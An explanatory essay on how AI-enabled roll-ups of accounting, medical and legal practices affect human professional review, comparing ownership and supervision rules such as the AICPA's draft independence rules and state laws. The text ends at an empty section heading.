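# AI-enabled roll-ups of licensed professions and what happens to human oversight

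## What AI roll-ups buy and what professional review does

A roll-up is a company that grows by buying many small firms in one trade and running them as a group. Investors have long done this with businesses such as veterinary clinics and plumbing companies. An AI roll-up buys firms and then uses artificial intelligence to do much of their work. In the past three years, investors have brought AI roll-ups to accounting, medicine and law. These are licensed professions, which only people or firms with a state licence may practise.

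Licensing exists because most clients cannot judge the work. A patient does not know whether the radiologist missed a shadow on the scan, and a bank that lends based on a company's audited accounts never sees the audit. The main safeguard is professional review, in which a qualified person checks the work before it reaches the client and has the authority to change or refuse it. An AI roll-up changes both who owns the firm and how the firm produces the work. It is unclear whether review still catches errors after these changes, and who bears the losses from the errors it misses.

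### The business model

In ordinary private equity, a fund buys a company, tries to raise its value and sells it, usually after three to five years (Vien 2026, CFO Brew). When a fund combines several firms, some of the gain comes from combining their back offices. In an account of the accounting firm UHY and its acquisitions, Thomson Reuters listed marketing, human resources, billing and technology as functions that merged firms stop paying for twice.

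AI roll-ups aim at the professional work as well. Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm*, an overview from late 2025, describes the strategy as buying several companies in one service sector, then remaking them with AI tools. Its main backers are venture capital firms, which normally take stakes in young technology companies. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) contrasts these buyers more sharply with older ones, saying that they want the customer relationships and intend to replace the work behind them. The venture firm General Catalyst describes itself in similar terms, offering roll-ups on its *CAPITAL* page "in which we infuse tech rather than just remove costs". Some of this is marketing, since a firm that prepares the same tax return in fewer paid hours has still removed costs.

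Small professional practices suit the plan well. Tax returns fall due every year and many clients stay with one accountant for decades, so the fees are steady. The market has many small firms, and a good number of their owners want to leave. Those with no successor and too few staff are willing to sell. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Fieldguide, which sells AI software to accountants. According to Fieldguide, the number of candidates for the certified public accountant (CPA) exam is at a 17-year low, and more than 75% of today's CPAs are likely to retire over the next decade. Fieldguide benefits if the shortage looks severe, but other professions are short of staff too. In the United Kingdom, demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 9% in 2024–25 while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures that Radiology Partners (2026), an American radiology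 company, cited when it announced a takeover.

Roll-ups also buy labour that AI might replace. In Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*, Marc Bhargava, who runs General Catalyst's programme, said the firm reviewed 70 service industries and picked the 10 where AI could have the most immediate effect. He said that AI frees up 30% to 50% of repetitive tasks and that profit margins at some of the companies had doubled within a year. These are an investor's claims about his own investments, and the percentage is a share of repetitive tasks, not of all the work a firm does.

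### Crete Professionals Alliance

Crete Professionals Alliance, of Tampa, Florida, is a good case to follow because its backers have published more than most. Jake Sloane and Frank Zhang founded it in 2023, after Sloane had built roll-ups in trades from veterinary care to plumbing. In 2024 Sloane brought in Thrive Capital, a venture firm with stakes in OpenAI and Stripe. Hu (2025), in *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*, reported that Crete planned to spend more than $500 million on US accounting firms over two years. At the time, it had more than 20 firms, with 900 employees and annual revenue above $300 million.

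Crete buys a majority stake in each firm and leaves the local accountants a minority one. Sloane told Hu that this departed from the traditional private equity approach, since the original shareholders stay actively involved. They do keep an interest in the firm's profits. But the majority owner can usually outvote them, so the minority stake does not by itself settle who decides how many hours a job may take. (Audit firms need a further arrangement, the alternative practice structure, in which accountants own the audit firm and investors own a linked company that provides its staff and systems.)

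Kareem Zaki, a partner at Thrive, said that selling software to accountants would not create enough value on its own in such a complex industry, and that roll-ups gave the fund more ownership and control. Thrive's engineers worked with OpenAI on tools for jobs such as data mapping and memo writing. Bennie Lewis, president of Assurance Dimensions, a Crete-owned firm in Tampa, said the tools saved his team hundreds of hours a month in audit testing, the part of an audit in which staff compare entries in the client's books with invoices, contracts and bank records. This is one executive's estimate, given without the team's total hours, and it doesn't show whether the team now finds more misstatements or fewer.

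Crete renamed itself Current in June 2026 and then reported having almost 30 firms, over 2,000 employees and more than $500 million in revenue. CPA Trendlines' *CPA PE Deal Tracker™* (2026) reported that Current's backer was earmarking up to $1 billion for more small and midsize practices. Steve Stagner, the chief executive, said that Current's holding period was "effectively forever". The company is three years old, so nobody can check yet whether it will keep to that, but if it does, it will avoid the pressure to prepare for a sale that comes with ordinary private equity.

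### Other buyers, and other professions

The backer is Thrive Holdings, which Joshua Kushner spun out of Thrive Capital in 2025 to buy and run such businesses. It raised $2 billion in August 2026 from investors including SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter Capital, which took its total past $3 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Thrive Holdings on $2 Billion Fundraise* (2026). The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* put the valuation at $12 billion and the number of businesses at more than 70, including over 50 accounting firms within Current and about 20 IT firms. OpenAI has owned part of Thrive Holdings since December 2025 and has placed its own staff inside the acquired companies, so the supplier of the AI has a stake in the firms that use it. The published figures on how well the tools work come from these same companies,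 and The Next Web noted that no auditor had checked any of the figures.

General Catalyst's programme is broader, but less of it involves the licensed professions than its size suggests. The firm raised $1.5 billion for the programme, according to its *Announcing Fund XII*, and by late 2025 Newcomer counted at least ten companies that General Catalyst had helped create and that were buying service businesses. The largest recent deals are outside the licensed professions. Long Lake, which started by managing homeowners' associations, agreed in May 2026 to pay $6.3 billion for a corporate travel company, according to Reuters' *Long Lake to buy AmEx corporate travel platform for $6.3 billion*. Aries Global, which acquires technology businesses, received $500 million in financing on December 1, according to Tech.eu's *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology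 businesses* (2026). In medicine, General Catalyst decided in 2024 to acquire a hospital system, Summa Health, and has since presented an "AI-native operating system" for it, made up largely of products from companies in which the firm invests.

In accounting, General Catalyst has so far bought no practices through Accrual, the company it created for the field. Accounting Today's *Startup raises $75M to bring AI to accounting* describes Accrual as a software maker with customers such as H&R Block and Armanino and no current plan to buy other businesses, though Hu called it an accounting firm. Accrual's first acquisition, announced later, was another software business, according to Pulse 2.0's *Accrual To Acquire Puzzle To Expand AI Platform Into Client Accounting Services*.

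Radiology Partners is an example from medicine. Its network includes more than 4,000 radiologists, and outside investors have put nearly $720 million into it, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners closes $720M growth equity investment*. The company has no licence to practise medicine and instead manages practices that physicians own, an arrangement known as a management services organization. In August 2026 it agreed, subject to regulators' approval, to buy Everlight, a British-based group of more than 800 radiologists who read scans remotely.

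Radiology Partners' AI tool, Mosaic Drafting, examines X-rays and head CT scans and writes a draft report for a radiologist to confirm. *Mosaic Clinical Technologies™ Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025) gives early results from the company's own studies. US law still limited the tool to investigational use at the time. Radiologists saved up to 76% of their reading time, and between 87% and 98% of the drafts needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits". That figure combines drafts that had one clinically significant mistake with drafts that had none. Patients depend on the radiologist to find that mistake in what may be a quarter of the usual time.

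In law, Lawhive runs a legal services firm whose human lawyers work with its own AI platform. Fortune (2026) distinguishes this model from that of companies that only sell AI to lawyers. Lawhive has bought Woodstock Legal Services, a British law firm, and Law Gazette reported that the combined business would focus on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. In March 2026, Lawhive opened a New York office to buy American law firms.

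### Owners and software can change separately

A firm can change owners without adopting new technology. Smith + Howard, an accounting firm backed by the private equity company TPG, has grown partly by buying smaller firms and is still exploring how AI could handle basic work, according to The Information's *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm’s Plans for AI and More Acquisitions*. A partnership can also adopt AI and keep the same partners, for example by using Basis. Bloomberg Government's *AI-for-Accounting Startup Basis Hits $1.15 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued the start-up at $1.15 billion in February 2026 and that its AI agents help accounting firms prepare financial statements and file tax returns.

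If errors rise after an AI roll-up buys a firm, the new owner may have cut review hours, the software may make mistakes that reviewers are not used to, or both. Research on investor-owned firms that don't use AI can help test only the first explanation, and an experiment on accountants with AI drafts can help test only the second. Neither shows how the two interact, for instance whether an owner under pressure to grow cuts review because the drafts look good.

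Ownership of accounting firms has changed quickly. The first large deal came in 2021, when TowerBrook Capital invested in EisnerAmper. Vien counted about 24 of the 100 largest US firms under private equity ownership by April 2026, including at least 10 of the top 30. But CPA Trendlines' *The PE Takeover* looked at almost 1,000 deals over ten years and found that only about 10% involved firms with assurance practices, which provide opinions, such as audit opinions, that outsiders rely on. Most of the other firms were too small for audit work.

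The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, reports a similar figure for a narrower group. Its *Audit Quality*, with data to the end of September 2026, finds that nearly 100 firms that audit listed companies or other "public interest entities" account for less than 10% of private equity investment activity. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because far more firms audit private companies and charities than audit listed companies, so the share with any assurance practice should be much higher. CPA Trendlines may be using "assurance" loosely. It seems safer to rely on the IFAC figure for what it covers and to treat a tenth as a rough guide to the rest.

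A count of deals also gives a two-partner tax office the same weight as a national firm. Grant Thornton, which has had a private equity owner since 2024, agreed to buy CBIZ. The purchase counts as one deal, but it would create a firm with more than $5 billion in annual US revenue, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new top 5 firm*. Investors' share of audit work could be much larger than a tenth, given how many of the top 30 firms they own.

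The nine tenths of deals that don't involve assurance also matter. The practices bought in those deals mostly prepare tax returns, keep books and give advice. An audit firm must meet rules on independence, meaning freedom from interests that could bias its opinion, and outsiders inspect its files. A tax practice faces much less of this, so any error its own reviewer misses will probably stay in the return unless the tax authority happens to check it.

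### How a tax return and an audit file get checked

Suppose a client has a salary, some savings and a house that she rents out for part of the year. She sends her accountant a wage statement, a form from the bank and two pages of handwritten expenses.

Without AI, a junior preparer sorts the papers, types the figures into tax software and works out anything the client hasn't worked out. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026), an account by engineers at Thrive Holdings and OpenAI, reports that the typing alone can take eight hours for returns of medium or greater complexity. The preparer is also best placed to notice that something is missing, because if the client forgot to send a form for a second bank account, nothing in the finished return will look wrong.

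A more experienced accountant then reviews the draft against the documents and last year's return. The reviewer looks for swapped digits, income that has disappeared since last year, or a new roof that the preparer has deducted as a repair when the tax rules require the owner to spread the cost over many years. Finally, a professional decides whether the positions in the return are defensible and the client's story is believable, then signs. In a small firm, the same person may review and sign, but these are separate jobs. After filing, the Internal Revenue Service compares wages and bank interest with what employers and banks have reported, so it catches a mistyped salary fairly soon. It has no such record of what a landlord spent on repairs, and it examines only a small share of returns in detail.

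AI now does most of the preparer's work. At Current's firms, the accountant uploads the client's files, and a system called Tax AI sorts them, extracts the figures with a citation to the source of each, and enters them in the tax software. Accountants correct the result and approve the final filing. Accrual's product also looks for missing information and drafts follow-up questions to the client, according to Coverager's *Accrual raises $75 million*. As a result, the reviewer may be the first person to read the file closely, whereas before she received the draft from a colleague who had handled every page and could be asked about it.

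Automation also changes how errors recur. Srinivasan and colleagues give examples in which the system might leave out the number of days the owner let the house at a fair rent, mishandle "other expenses", or mix up several properties in one set of papers. A tired preparer could make any of these mistakes once, but software can repeat it on every return of the same type. That is worse if no one notices, but if someone does, it becomes an advantage because engineers can correct the error everywhere. Current's system depends on catching these repeated errors. It records each change an accountant makes, groups similar ones, and passes recurrent failures to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which proposes a fix for engineers to approve.

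Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season. Srinivasan and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97%, and Current reports up to 98%. The share of returns on which the system filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly is more informative. It rose from about a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later. Despite that fast progress, about one return in seven still had more than a quarter of its fields wrong or empty, so reviewers could not safely treat the drafts as nearly finished.

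The companies measure correctness by comparing the system's draft with the return that the accountant eventually filed. If the accountant overlooks a mistake in the draft, the two agree and the comparison finds no error. The figures can therefore show how much the accountants corrected, but not the residual error rate, the share of returns that still contain an error after review, which is what matters to the client. To measure that rate, someone would have to prepare a sample of the returns again from the original papers.

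An audit follows a similar path, but its purpose is to find misstatements. Junior staff trace entries in the client's books to invoices and bank records. A manager reviews their file and looks for weak evidence, such as a sample that is too small or an odd item that someone explained away. The partner who signs the opinion has to judge the larger matters, such as whether the client's managers have been too optimistic about collecting customers' debts. For a listed company, a second partner from outside the team must also approve the report before the firm issues it. Inspectors or other accountants may examine the file later, but investors will already have relied on the opinion by then, so these inspections mainly help improve future audits.

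AI can take over much of the tracing and some of the writing, as at Assurance Dimensions. But auditing differs from preparing tax returns, where the AI mainly has to copy the client's papers faithfully. An auditor has to consider that the papers might be false, and a forged invoice will match a false entry in the books. People miss forgeries too, but a junior who spends a week with a client's records has some chance of noticing that a supplier looks odd, and that chance shrinks if nobody reads the records.

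### When a review counts as oversight

A signature shows that someone approved the work, but not that they could have found a mistake or would have acted on one. Review amounts to oversight only if the reviewer has the time and information to find an error, the authority to stop the work, and a reason to use that authority. A partner-owned firm with no AI can fail on any of these, most easily in the last week before a filing deadline, so it is fairer to compare an AI roll-up with firms as they were than with an ideal.

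IFAC's list of the risks of private equity ownership covers time, authority and motives, though it concerns audits and does not discuss AI. It warns that pressure for returns could lead firms to allocate fewer staff hours and perform fewer procedures. It reports concern that new boards will reduce audit partners' control over which clients they accept and how they carry out the work. It also worries that pay may reward audit leaders for profit, and that investors whom the law shields from the cost of a failed audit may care less about quality. But IFAC also notes that investors who paid for a firm's reputation lose money if a scandal ruins it, and that a well-drafted contract between the audit firm and the investors' company can guarantee the partners enough staff and protect their budgets from interference.

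Tax AI may well give reviewers better information than they had before. A reviewer who can see the source of every figure can check one in seconds instead of searching a folder. Accountants at Current's firms also keep the formal authority to correct a return and approve its filing. It is harder to tell from outside whether they feel free to hold a return back for a day when the owner is counting on growth.

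It is doubtful whether the software leaves more time for review. Srinivasan and colleagues report that Tax AI saves about a third of preparation time and raises throughput by about 50%. Staff who need two thirds of the time for each return can finish one and a half times as many, but only if they spend all the time saved on more returns. Both companies also describe an accountant who spent 180 hours preparing returns one year and 15 the next, a much larger saving than the average of 31%. She used the time to call all her clients, go through their returns with them, and take on new clients. The calls may have revealed some errors, because a client knows whether she has a second bank account, but the new clients also meant more returns to review.

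## What licensing rules require of owners and reviewers

State accountancy boards set no minimum hours for reviewing a tax return or an audit file, so each firm chooses what to do with the time software saves. Two sets of licensing rules affect that choice. Ownership rules limit who may hold shares and votes in a practice. Supervision rules determine who must do the work, oversee it or sign it, and how closely that person must take part. An investor can comply with the ownership rules and still control the budget, staffing and pay. The amount of review then depends on what the supervision rules require and whether anyone enforces them.

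In accounting, the ownership rules mainly cover attest services, such as audits, in which a licensed accountant gives a formal opinion. Tax preparation, which makes up much of what accounting roll-ups buy, mostly falls outside these rules, so an investor can own a tax preparation business outright. Most states let people without a CPA licence prepare returns for a fee. Federal rules require the paid preparer to sign the return and hold CPAs to a general duty of diligence.

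### How investors buy into an audit firm

The National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), which represents the boards that license accountants, sets out the ownership rules for audit firms in its white paper *Alternative Practice Structures & Private Equity* (2025). Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands require CPAs to own all of an audit firm, and every other jurisdiction requires them to own a majority. At least 44 jurisdictions also require any other owner to be an individual who works actively in the firm. A private equity fund meets neither condition, so it cannot buy any share of an audit firm in those jurisdictions.

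Investors use an alternative practice structure instead. Accounting firms developed these in the 1990s, when they wanted outside money and partners for their consulting work. Suppose a partnership does audits, tax returns and consulting. The partners split it in two. One firm keeps the audit licence and clients, and the CPAs still own it. A new company takes over the tax and consulting work, and usually the offices, software and staff as well. The investor buys, say, 60% of the company from the partners for cash, and they keep the rest. Under a services agreement, the company supplies nearly everything the firm needs to carry out an audit.

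Draft ethics rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main national body, describe the usual terms. The South Dakota Board of Accountancy's *Proposed Agenda* (2026) reproduces the draft in full. The company may employ the audit partners and their teams and lease them back to the audit firm, along with equipment and office space. Clients pay audit fees to the audit firm, which pays a substantial amount of its revenue to the company.

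The company also provides information technology, according to NASBA. In an AI roll-up, the investor-owned company therefore probably chooses and configures the auditors' AI tools and decides when they change. The partner who signs the opinion is then responsible for work done with software she does not control. A services agreement could give her a veto over new tools, but the ownership rules don't require it to.

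Under the arrangement that the AICPA draft describes, the audit firm and the company have separate boards. The audit partners remain responsible for decisions about clients, engagements, staff and quality, and their board is "involved in" the firm's budget. But the company's board, on which the investor often has seats in proportion to its stake, has the authority to approve that budget, including what the audit partners earn. A partner who thinks a file needs another 40 hours of work is entitled to order them, but she may find that the company hired too few people that year for anyone to have 40 hours free, and that the board that approves her pay is watching her margins.

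In its response to the draft, NASBA (2026) doubted that an audit firm with no employees or resources of its own can operate independently when the company that leases it staff also sets their pay. The usual agreement lets the audit firm leave if the relationship no longer meets professional standards, but the firm would then have to find staff, software and offices before it could finish its next audit. The threat to leave is therefore not very credible except in a crisis.

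The supervision rules for audits are more demanding than the ownership rules. Auditing standards require the partner in charge to direct the team, review its work and be involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for its conclusions. The firm must also run a system of quality management, meaning the policies, resources and monitoring it uses to control the quality of all its work. But the standards set no minimum review time and no limit on how many audits one partner may sign. Other accounting firms enforce the standards through peer reviews of private-company audit work, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does so by inspecting audits of listed companies.

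### The AICPA's draft rules on independence

The AICPA's ethics code has more legal force than a trade association's code normally would. According to NASBA, at least 37 state boards have adopted it in whole or in part, and eight more have codes that refer to it or draw heavily on it. The code's existing guidance on alternative practice structures dates from 2000 and assumes that a public company controls the business linked to the audit firm. Private equity ownership is more complicated because a fund may own 30% of the business, several funds with different managers may belong to one sponsor, and each fund may own other companies that need auditors.

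The AICPA's ethics committee therefore issued an exposure draft in December 2025. It distinguishes an investor that controls the company from one that has only "significant influence" over it, which accounting rules generally presume at 20% of the votes. The draft names four situations in which the audit firm loses its independence and no safeguard can restore it:

- A member of the company's governing body holds a key position at an audit client, and the investor has at least significant influence over the company.
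- The client, or an affiliate of a client whose financial statements the firm audits, is one of the entities above the company, such as the fund, its general partner, its investment adviser or the private equity firm.
- The client has a direct financial interest in the company, or the client's officers or directors own more than 5% of its shares.
- The investor controls the company and also controls the client, or has significant influence over a client that is material to the investor.

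If a private equity firm controls the company with a 60% stake, the audit firm cannot audit a software business that the private equity firm also controls through any of its funds. If the stake is 40%, the rule may depend on whether the software business is material, meaning large enough to matter to the fund that owns it. If the business isn't material, the auditors have to weigh the threat to their independence and decide for themselves whether to take the audit.

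NASBA considers the AICPA's version much too loose. Very few single holdings are material to a large investor, so an owner with 49% could escape most of the restrictions. NASBA asked for a flat rule that would treat anyone with a financial interest above 5% as having influence. The firm could not take that investor, or the entities within its structure, as assurance clients. The drawback is that the rule would bar an audit firm from auditing a fund's other companies even if the fund held a passive 6% stake and had little say in how the firm works. But a board could apply the rule without a specialist, which it could hardly do with the AICPA's version.

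The draft affects professional review most through its rules on pay. A member of the company's board who can recommend or approve an individual audit partner's pay becomes a "covered member", someone subject to the same personal independence rules as people in a position to influence the audit. A board member who approves only the total pool for partners is not automatically covered, and the firm has to assess the case. The draft lets both kinds of board member keep their power over pay, and mainly ensures that whoever holds it has no forbidden ties to the audit client.

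The committee proposes to add two examples to the code's list of "undue influence" threats: an investor pressing the audit firm to meet targets, and an investor's representative taking part in decisions about independence, quality management or the pay of audit partners. But the draft also says that in these structures, a board with investor representatives commonly approves partners' pay. Every firm with this common arrangement would therefore have to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and would have considerable room to decide what is acceptable. NASBA wrote that no safeguard can overcome this threat, whether the investor's side influences the pay of individual partners or the pay pool as a whole.

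The draft does not discuss AI, but one provision could matter a great deal to AI roll-ups. An investor that only invests and advises on budget or strategy would stay outside the audit firm's "network", the group of entities that must be independent of its audit clients. Winston & Strawn, a law firm that advises investors, calls this a significant carve-out for passive sponsors in *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments* (2026). Supplying resources for the delivery of professional services is one of the factors that count against an investor.

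An owner whose engineers build the software that prepares the tax returns seems to do that. If Thrive Holdings controls Current in the draft's sense, Thrive and the other businesses it controls would probably belong to the network. Its IT firms then could not, for example, design the accounting system of a company that one of Current's firms audits. On this reading, the AICPA would restrict a hands-on AI owner more than a passive fund. But the restriction only concerns which clients the group may serve, so a firm could comply fully even if its partners spent ten minutes on each file.

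### Comments and the second draft

AICPA's *Comment letters* lists at least 81 letters on the proposal, from state boards, universities and firms such as KPMG, Ernst & Young and Citrin Cooperman. The committee's earlier discussion paper drew 36. In TXCPA's *PSC Comments on Proposed AICPA Code Revisions Addressing Alternative Practice Structures*, the Texas society of CPAs supported the changes and asked for clearer requirements that would apply consistently to all attest services.

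NASBA's letter was the more critical, and three of its objections go beyond the 5% threshold. First, the draft would let one investor own two accounting groups that do not cooperate, even if one audits a company and the other supplies that company with an outsourced finance chief, which a single firm could never do. The draft also requires firms to act on some threats to independence only when they know of them or have reason to believe they exist, with no duty to monitor for them. NASBA thinks this contradicts the quality management standard. Finally, NASBA said most boards would need to hire outside experts to analyse the agreements, and would otherwise depend too heavily on peer review and PCAOB inspections.

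The comments led the committee to reconsider. *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that in August 2026 the committee discussed revising the definition of a network firm and adding an interpretation to prohibit audit clients from investing in firms. The first draft had already ruled out direct investment by a client in the linked company, so the new interpretation may mostly extend that ban rather than change the principle. The article mentions neither the 5% threshold nor partners' pay. The committee planned to take up a second exposure draft in October. On November 3, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures* that the AICPA was consulting on revised guidance.

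The committee still has to consider the new comments, so final rules are some way off. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA proposes changes to independence guidelines related to private equity* noted that, under the first draft, the rules would take effect a year after adoption. That draft proposed no minimum review time or caseload limit, and NASBA did not press for either in its letter. Both bodies treat the danger as a conflict of interest. Reviewers who have no conflict but too many files fall under the quality management standards.

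### Medicine

Many states prohibit the corporate practice of medicine, which means that a company without a medical licence may not practise medicine and usually may not employ physicians to do so. The rule is meant to keep shareholders from making medical decisions that belong to doctors. Investors comply through management services organizations such as Radiology Partners. The physicians' practice makes the medical decisions, and the investor-owned organization supplies billing, office staff and software for a fee.

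Physicians can own a practice and have little control over it. In a common arrangement, a single doctor on good terms with the management company owns all the shares and has signed an agreement that lets the company decide who may take them over. If she objects to how the company wants to staff the practice, the company can arrange to replace her with another doctor. The practice still complies with the ownership rule because a licensed physician always holds every share. The rule sets no minimum time per patient or maximum caseload, and it has no reliable test of whether the owner is in charge.

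Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which became law in June 2025, targets this arrangement. It bars a management organization from owning a majority of a medical practice it manages, and limits its power over the transfer of the practice's shares. It also prohibits "de facto control" over the practice's operations where this affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Acts the law lists as such control include setting clinicians' schedules or pay, setting clinical staffing levels, and specifying how long a clinician may see a patient. Organizations that existed before the law have until January 2029 to comply. Several kinds of provider are exempt, including telemedicine companies with no clinic in the state.

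California's Senate Bill 351, in force since January 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds involved with medical or dental practices from interfering with the professional judgment of physicians or dentists. The statute's examples of interference include deciding how many patients a doctor sees in a given period and how many hours she works. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations.

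Both laws come closer than anything in accounting to protecting the time a reviewer needs, and Oregon's is a serious attempt to test who is in control. But they reserve the decision about time to clinicians without setting an amount, so physician-owners who share in the profits can still choose a punishing pace. It is unclear how the laws apply when software sets the pace. A company might install a tool that drafts radiology reports and plan for fewer radiologists because each should read more scans. In Oregon, this could well count as setting staffing levels. California's law is harder to apply because the company would not have told any radiologist how many scans to read.

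One area of American medicine has numerical limits on workload. Federal laboratory rules let a technician who screens Pap smears for signs of cancer examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and require that maximum to be spread over at least eight hours. Congress called for limits in 1988, after reports that laboratories were pushing technicians to read slides too fast. The rules also require laboratories to re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technicians judge negative, so they can estimate the remaining error rate. After imaging systems began to pick out the suspicious areas of a slide, regulators decided that a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those areas. Such a cap is easier to write for Pap smears, which are much alike, than for tax returns or audits, but it shows that regulators can limit the workload of people who check a machine's output.

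### Law

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that most states have adopted in some form. Rule 5.4, on ownership, is stricter than the equivalent rule in accounting. Under it, a lawyer may not share legal fees with a non-lawyer, form a partnership with one to practise law, or practise in a company in which a non-lawyer owns any interest. She also may not let her professional judgment be directed by anyone who employs or pays her.

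Even a 1% stake breaks the rule, so Lawhive cannot buy a New York law firm as it bought Woodstock Legal Services in England, where the law allows outside owners. American investors have begun to copy the model used in medicine, with lawyers owning the firm and an investor-owned company supplying the staff, marketing and technology. Because of the ban on sharing fees, charging the firm a percentage of its revenue is risky, and a fixed or cost-based charge is safer. Audit firms do not face this ban and can pass most of their revenue to the investors' company.

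Rule 5.3 requires lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure the firm has measures that keep non-lawyers' work compatible with the lawyers' own duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer has a similar duty. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from non-lawyer "assistants" to non-lawyer "assistance" to make clear that it also covers outside services. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on generative AI, applies these duties to AI tools. How much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task.

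That is sensible, because a brief full of case citations needs more checking than a letter confirming an appointment. But the firm decides how much checking is enough. Rule 5.3 sets no minimum review time or caseload limit, and "reasonable efforts" is a weak test of a reviewer's control. A disciplinary body will usually consider whether the firm's efforts were reasonable only after a client or a judge has complained.

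Arizona has gone furthest in opening up ownership. Its Supreme Court abolished Rule 5.4 from January 2021 and now licenses alternative business structures, which are law firms that nonlawyers may own or help run. In 2025 it licensed one owned by KPMG. Each firm must have a compliance lawyer responsible for policies that keep it within the ethics rules. This is the simplest way for an AI roll-up to enter the American legal market because it needs no separate company, and it also makes clearer who is in charge. However, the compliance lawyer works for the owners she has to police, and Arizona sets no standard for review time or caseload that she could hold them to.

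### Engineering

Engineering licensing rules, by contrast, put more weight on supervision than on ownership. Many states let an ordinary company offer engineering services if a licensed engineer is in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which represents the licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership body, says the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion. An engineer who reviews drawings prepared by others without having been involved in the design does not qualify.

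California's regulations require an engineer who signs a project's documents to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions made on the project. Her answers must be detailed enough to show that she made those decisions and knew enough to make them. The questions may concern the design criteria, the methods of analysis or the choice of materials.

If software designs the steel frame of a warehouse, an engineer who specified the loads, chose the method of analysis and rejected two of the software's proposals for good reasons can seal the drawings. Someone who only checked the finished drawings and found no mistakes should not seal them, even if the design is safe.

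Many reviewers in AI roll-ups would fail this standard, including an accountant who first sees a client's return after Tax AI has filled it in. But most entries on a tax return are copied figures that involve no design decisions, so an accountant can check them properly without having been involved from the start. Applying the engineering rule in full would ban AI drafts that may well be better than a junior's. The rule fits audit judgments much better. A peer reviewer could ask the signing partner why she chose that sample size or believed the client's estimate of unpaid debts, and a partner who had only approved an AI-written memo would have trouble answering.

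The responsible charge rule does not set a minimum review time or a caseload limit either. Boards also depend heavily on complaints, so an engineer who seals drawings she has barely seen may go undiscovered for years. The rule does, however, define control in a way that a company cannot satisfy by restructuring its ownership.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Defenders of the existing system can point out that it leaves the licence with the audit partner, who signs the audit and can lose the right to sign if the work is bad, whoever owns the non-audit business. Alternative practice structures are also not new. Daniel Dustin, NASBA's president, told The newsLINK Group (2025) about an early case in which a buyer took over the non-audit business of the New York firm Goldstein Golub Kessler. The state's education department hired a consultant to study the controls, who concluded that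 they were adequate and that the deal had not impaired independence.

That evidence is thin because it concerns one firm, in a deal made before private equity and AI arrived in the profession, and because the consultant assessed controls rather than counting errors in audits. Dustin acknowledges that the model has changed since private equity arrived.

A better argument for leaving the details to professionals is that fixed numbers are crude. Two hours may be too long for a return with one salary and too short for one with six rental properties. Where AI makes checking faster, a legal minimum would make clients pay for idle hours. Outside investment can also help firms that might otherwise close. In TXCPA's *NASBA Private Equity Task Force White Paper* (2026), the Texas society's peer review committee listed capital, modernisation and succession among the benefits, but insisted that these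 must not compromise independence or professional judgment.

Critics reply that the ownership rules protect the form of the profession but little of its substance. NYCPA, the New York society of CPAs, cited two of them from a Bloomberg Law report. Haley Lyons, who chairs Oregon's accountancy board, called private equity "a very profit-driven, short-term ownership structure". Elizabeth Almer of Portland State University said that some structures seem designed to fall outside the legal definition of public accounting while delivering much the same services. *Modern Firms, Modern Rules*, from CalCPA, the California society of CPAs, also notes that private equity is changing firms faster than many of the existing rules were designed to handle.

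The advice investors receive partly supports the critics. Winston & Strawn told private equity clients that board seats and authority over pay would determine which of their people the independence rules cover, and that they should design the governance accordingly. This advice is lawful and ordinary, but it means an investor can come under lighter rules by moving a formal power from one board member to another, or from individual pay to the pay pool, while keeping about the same influence on the audit partners.

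British regulators try to check who controls an audit firm in practice. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) supervises many British audit firms, in which people with an audit qualification must hold a majority of the votes. In ICAEW's *What private equity might mean for a firm’s audit status* (2025), Elaine Griffiths, an ICAEW director, said that it has to make sure a proposed arrangement is "not just artificial", since outside investors may still exert influence under an arrangement that works on paper. She said that auditors may not have unfettered control if they need a third party's approval for anything material. An American audit firm whose budget needs the approval of an investor-backed board might have trouble passing that test. ICAEW urges firms to contact it early in a deal, while the terms can still be changed. But because the test concerns who controls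 the firm's policy, a firm can pass even if its reviewers are badly overworked.

The critics of the ownership rules have the stronger argument. A rule does little to protect review if a practice can satisfy it with one replaceable doctor or an audit firm that employs nobody. The supervision rules are sounder, especially in auditing and engineering, where they require real involvement. Their weakness is enforcement, because a board rarely learns how much time a reviewer had until there is an inspection or a complaint. NASBA's white paper lists core questions for boards about pay, conflicts of interest, disclosure and coordination between states, but none about review hours, files per reviewer or control over AI tools. A board could ask about all three when a firm renews its permit, and would need much less expertise to read the answers than to analyse a services agreement.

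## How incentives and workload can weaken review

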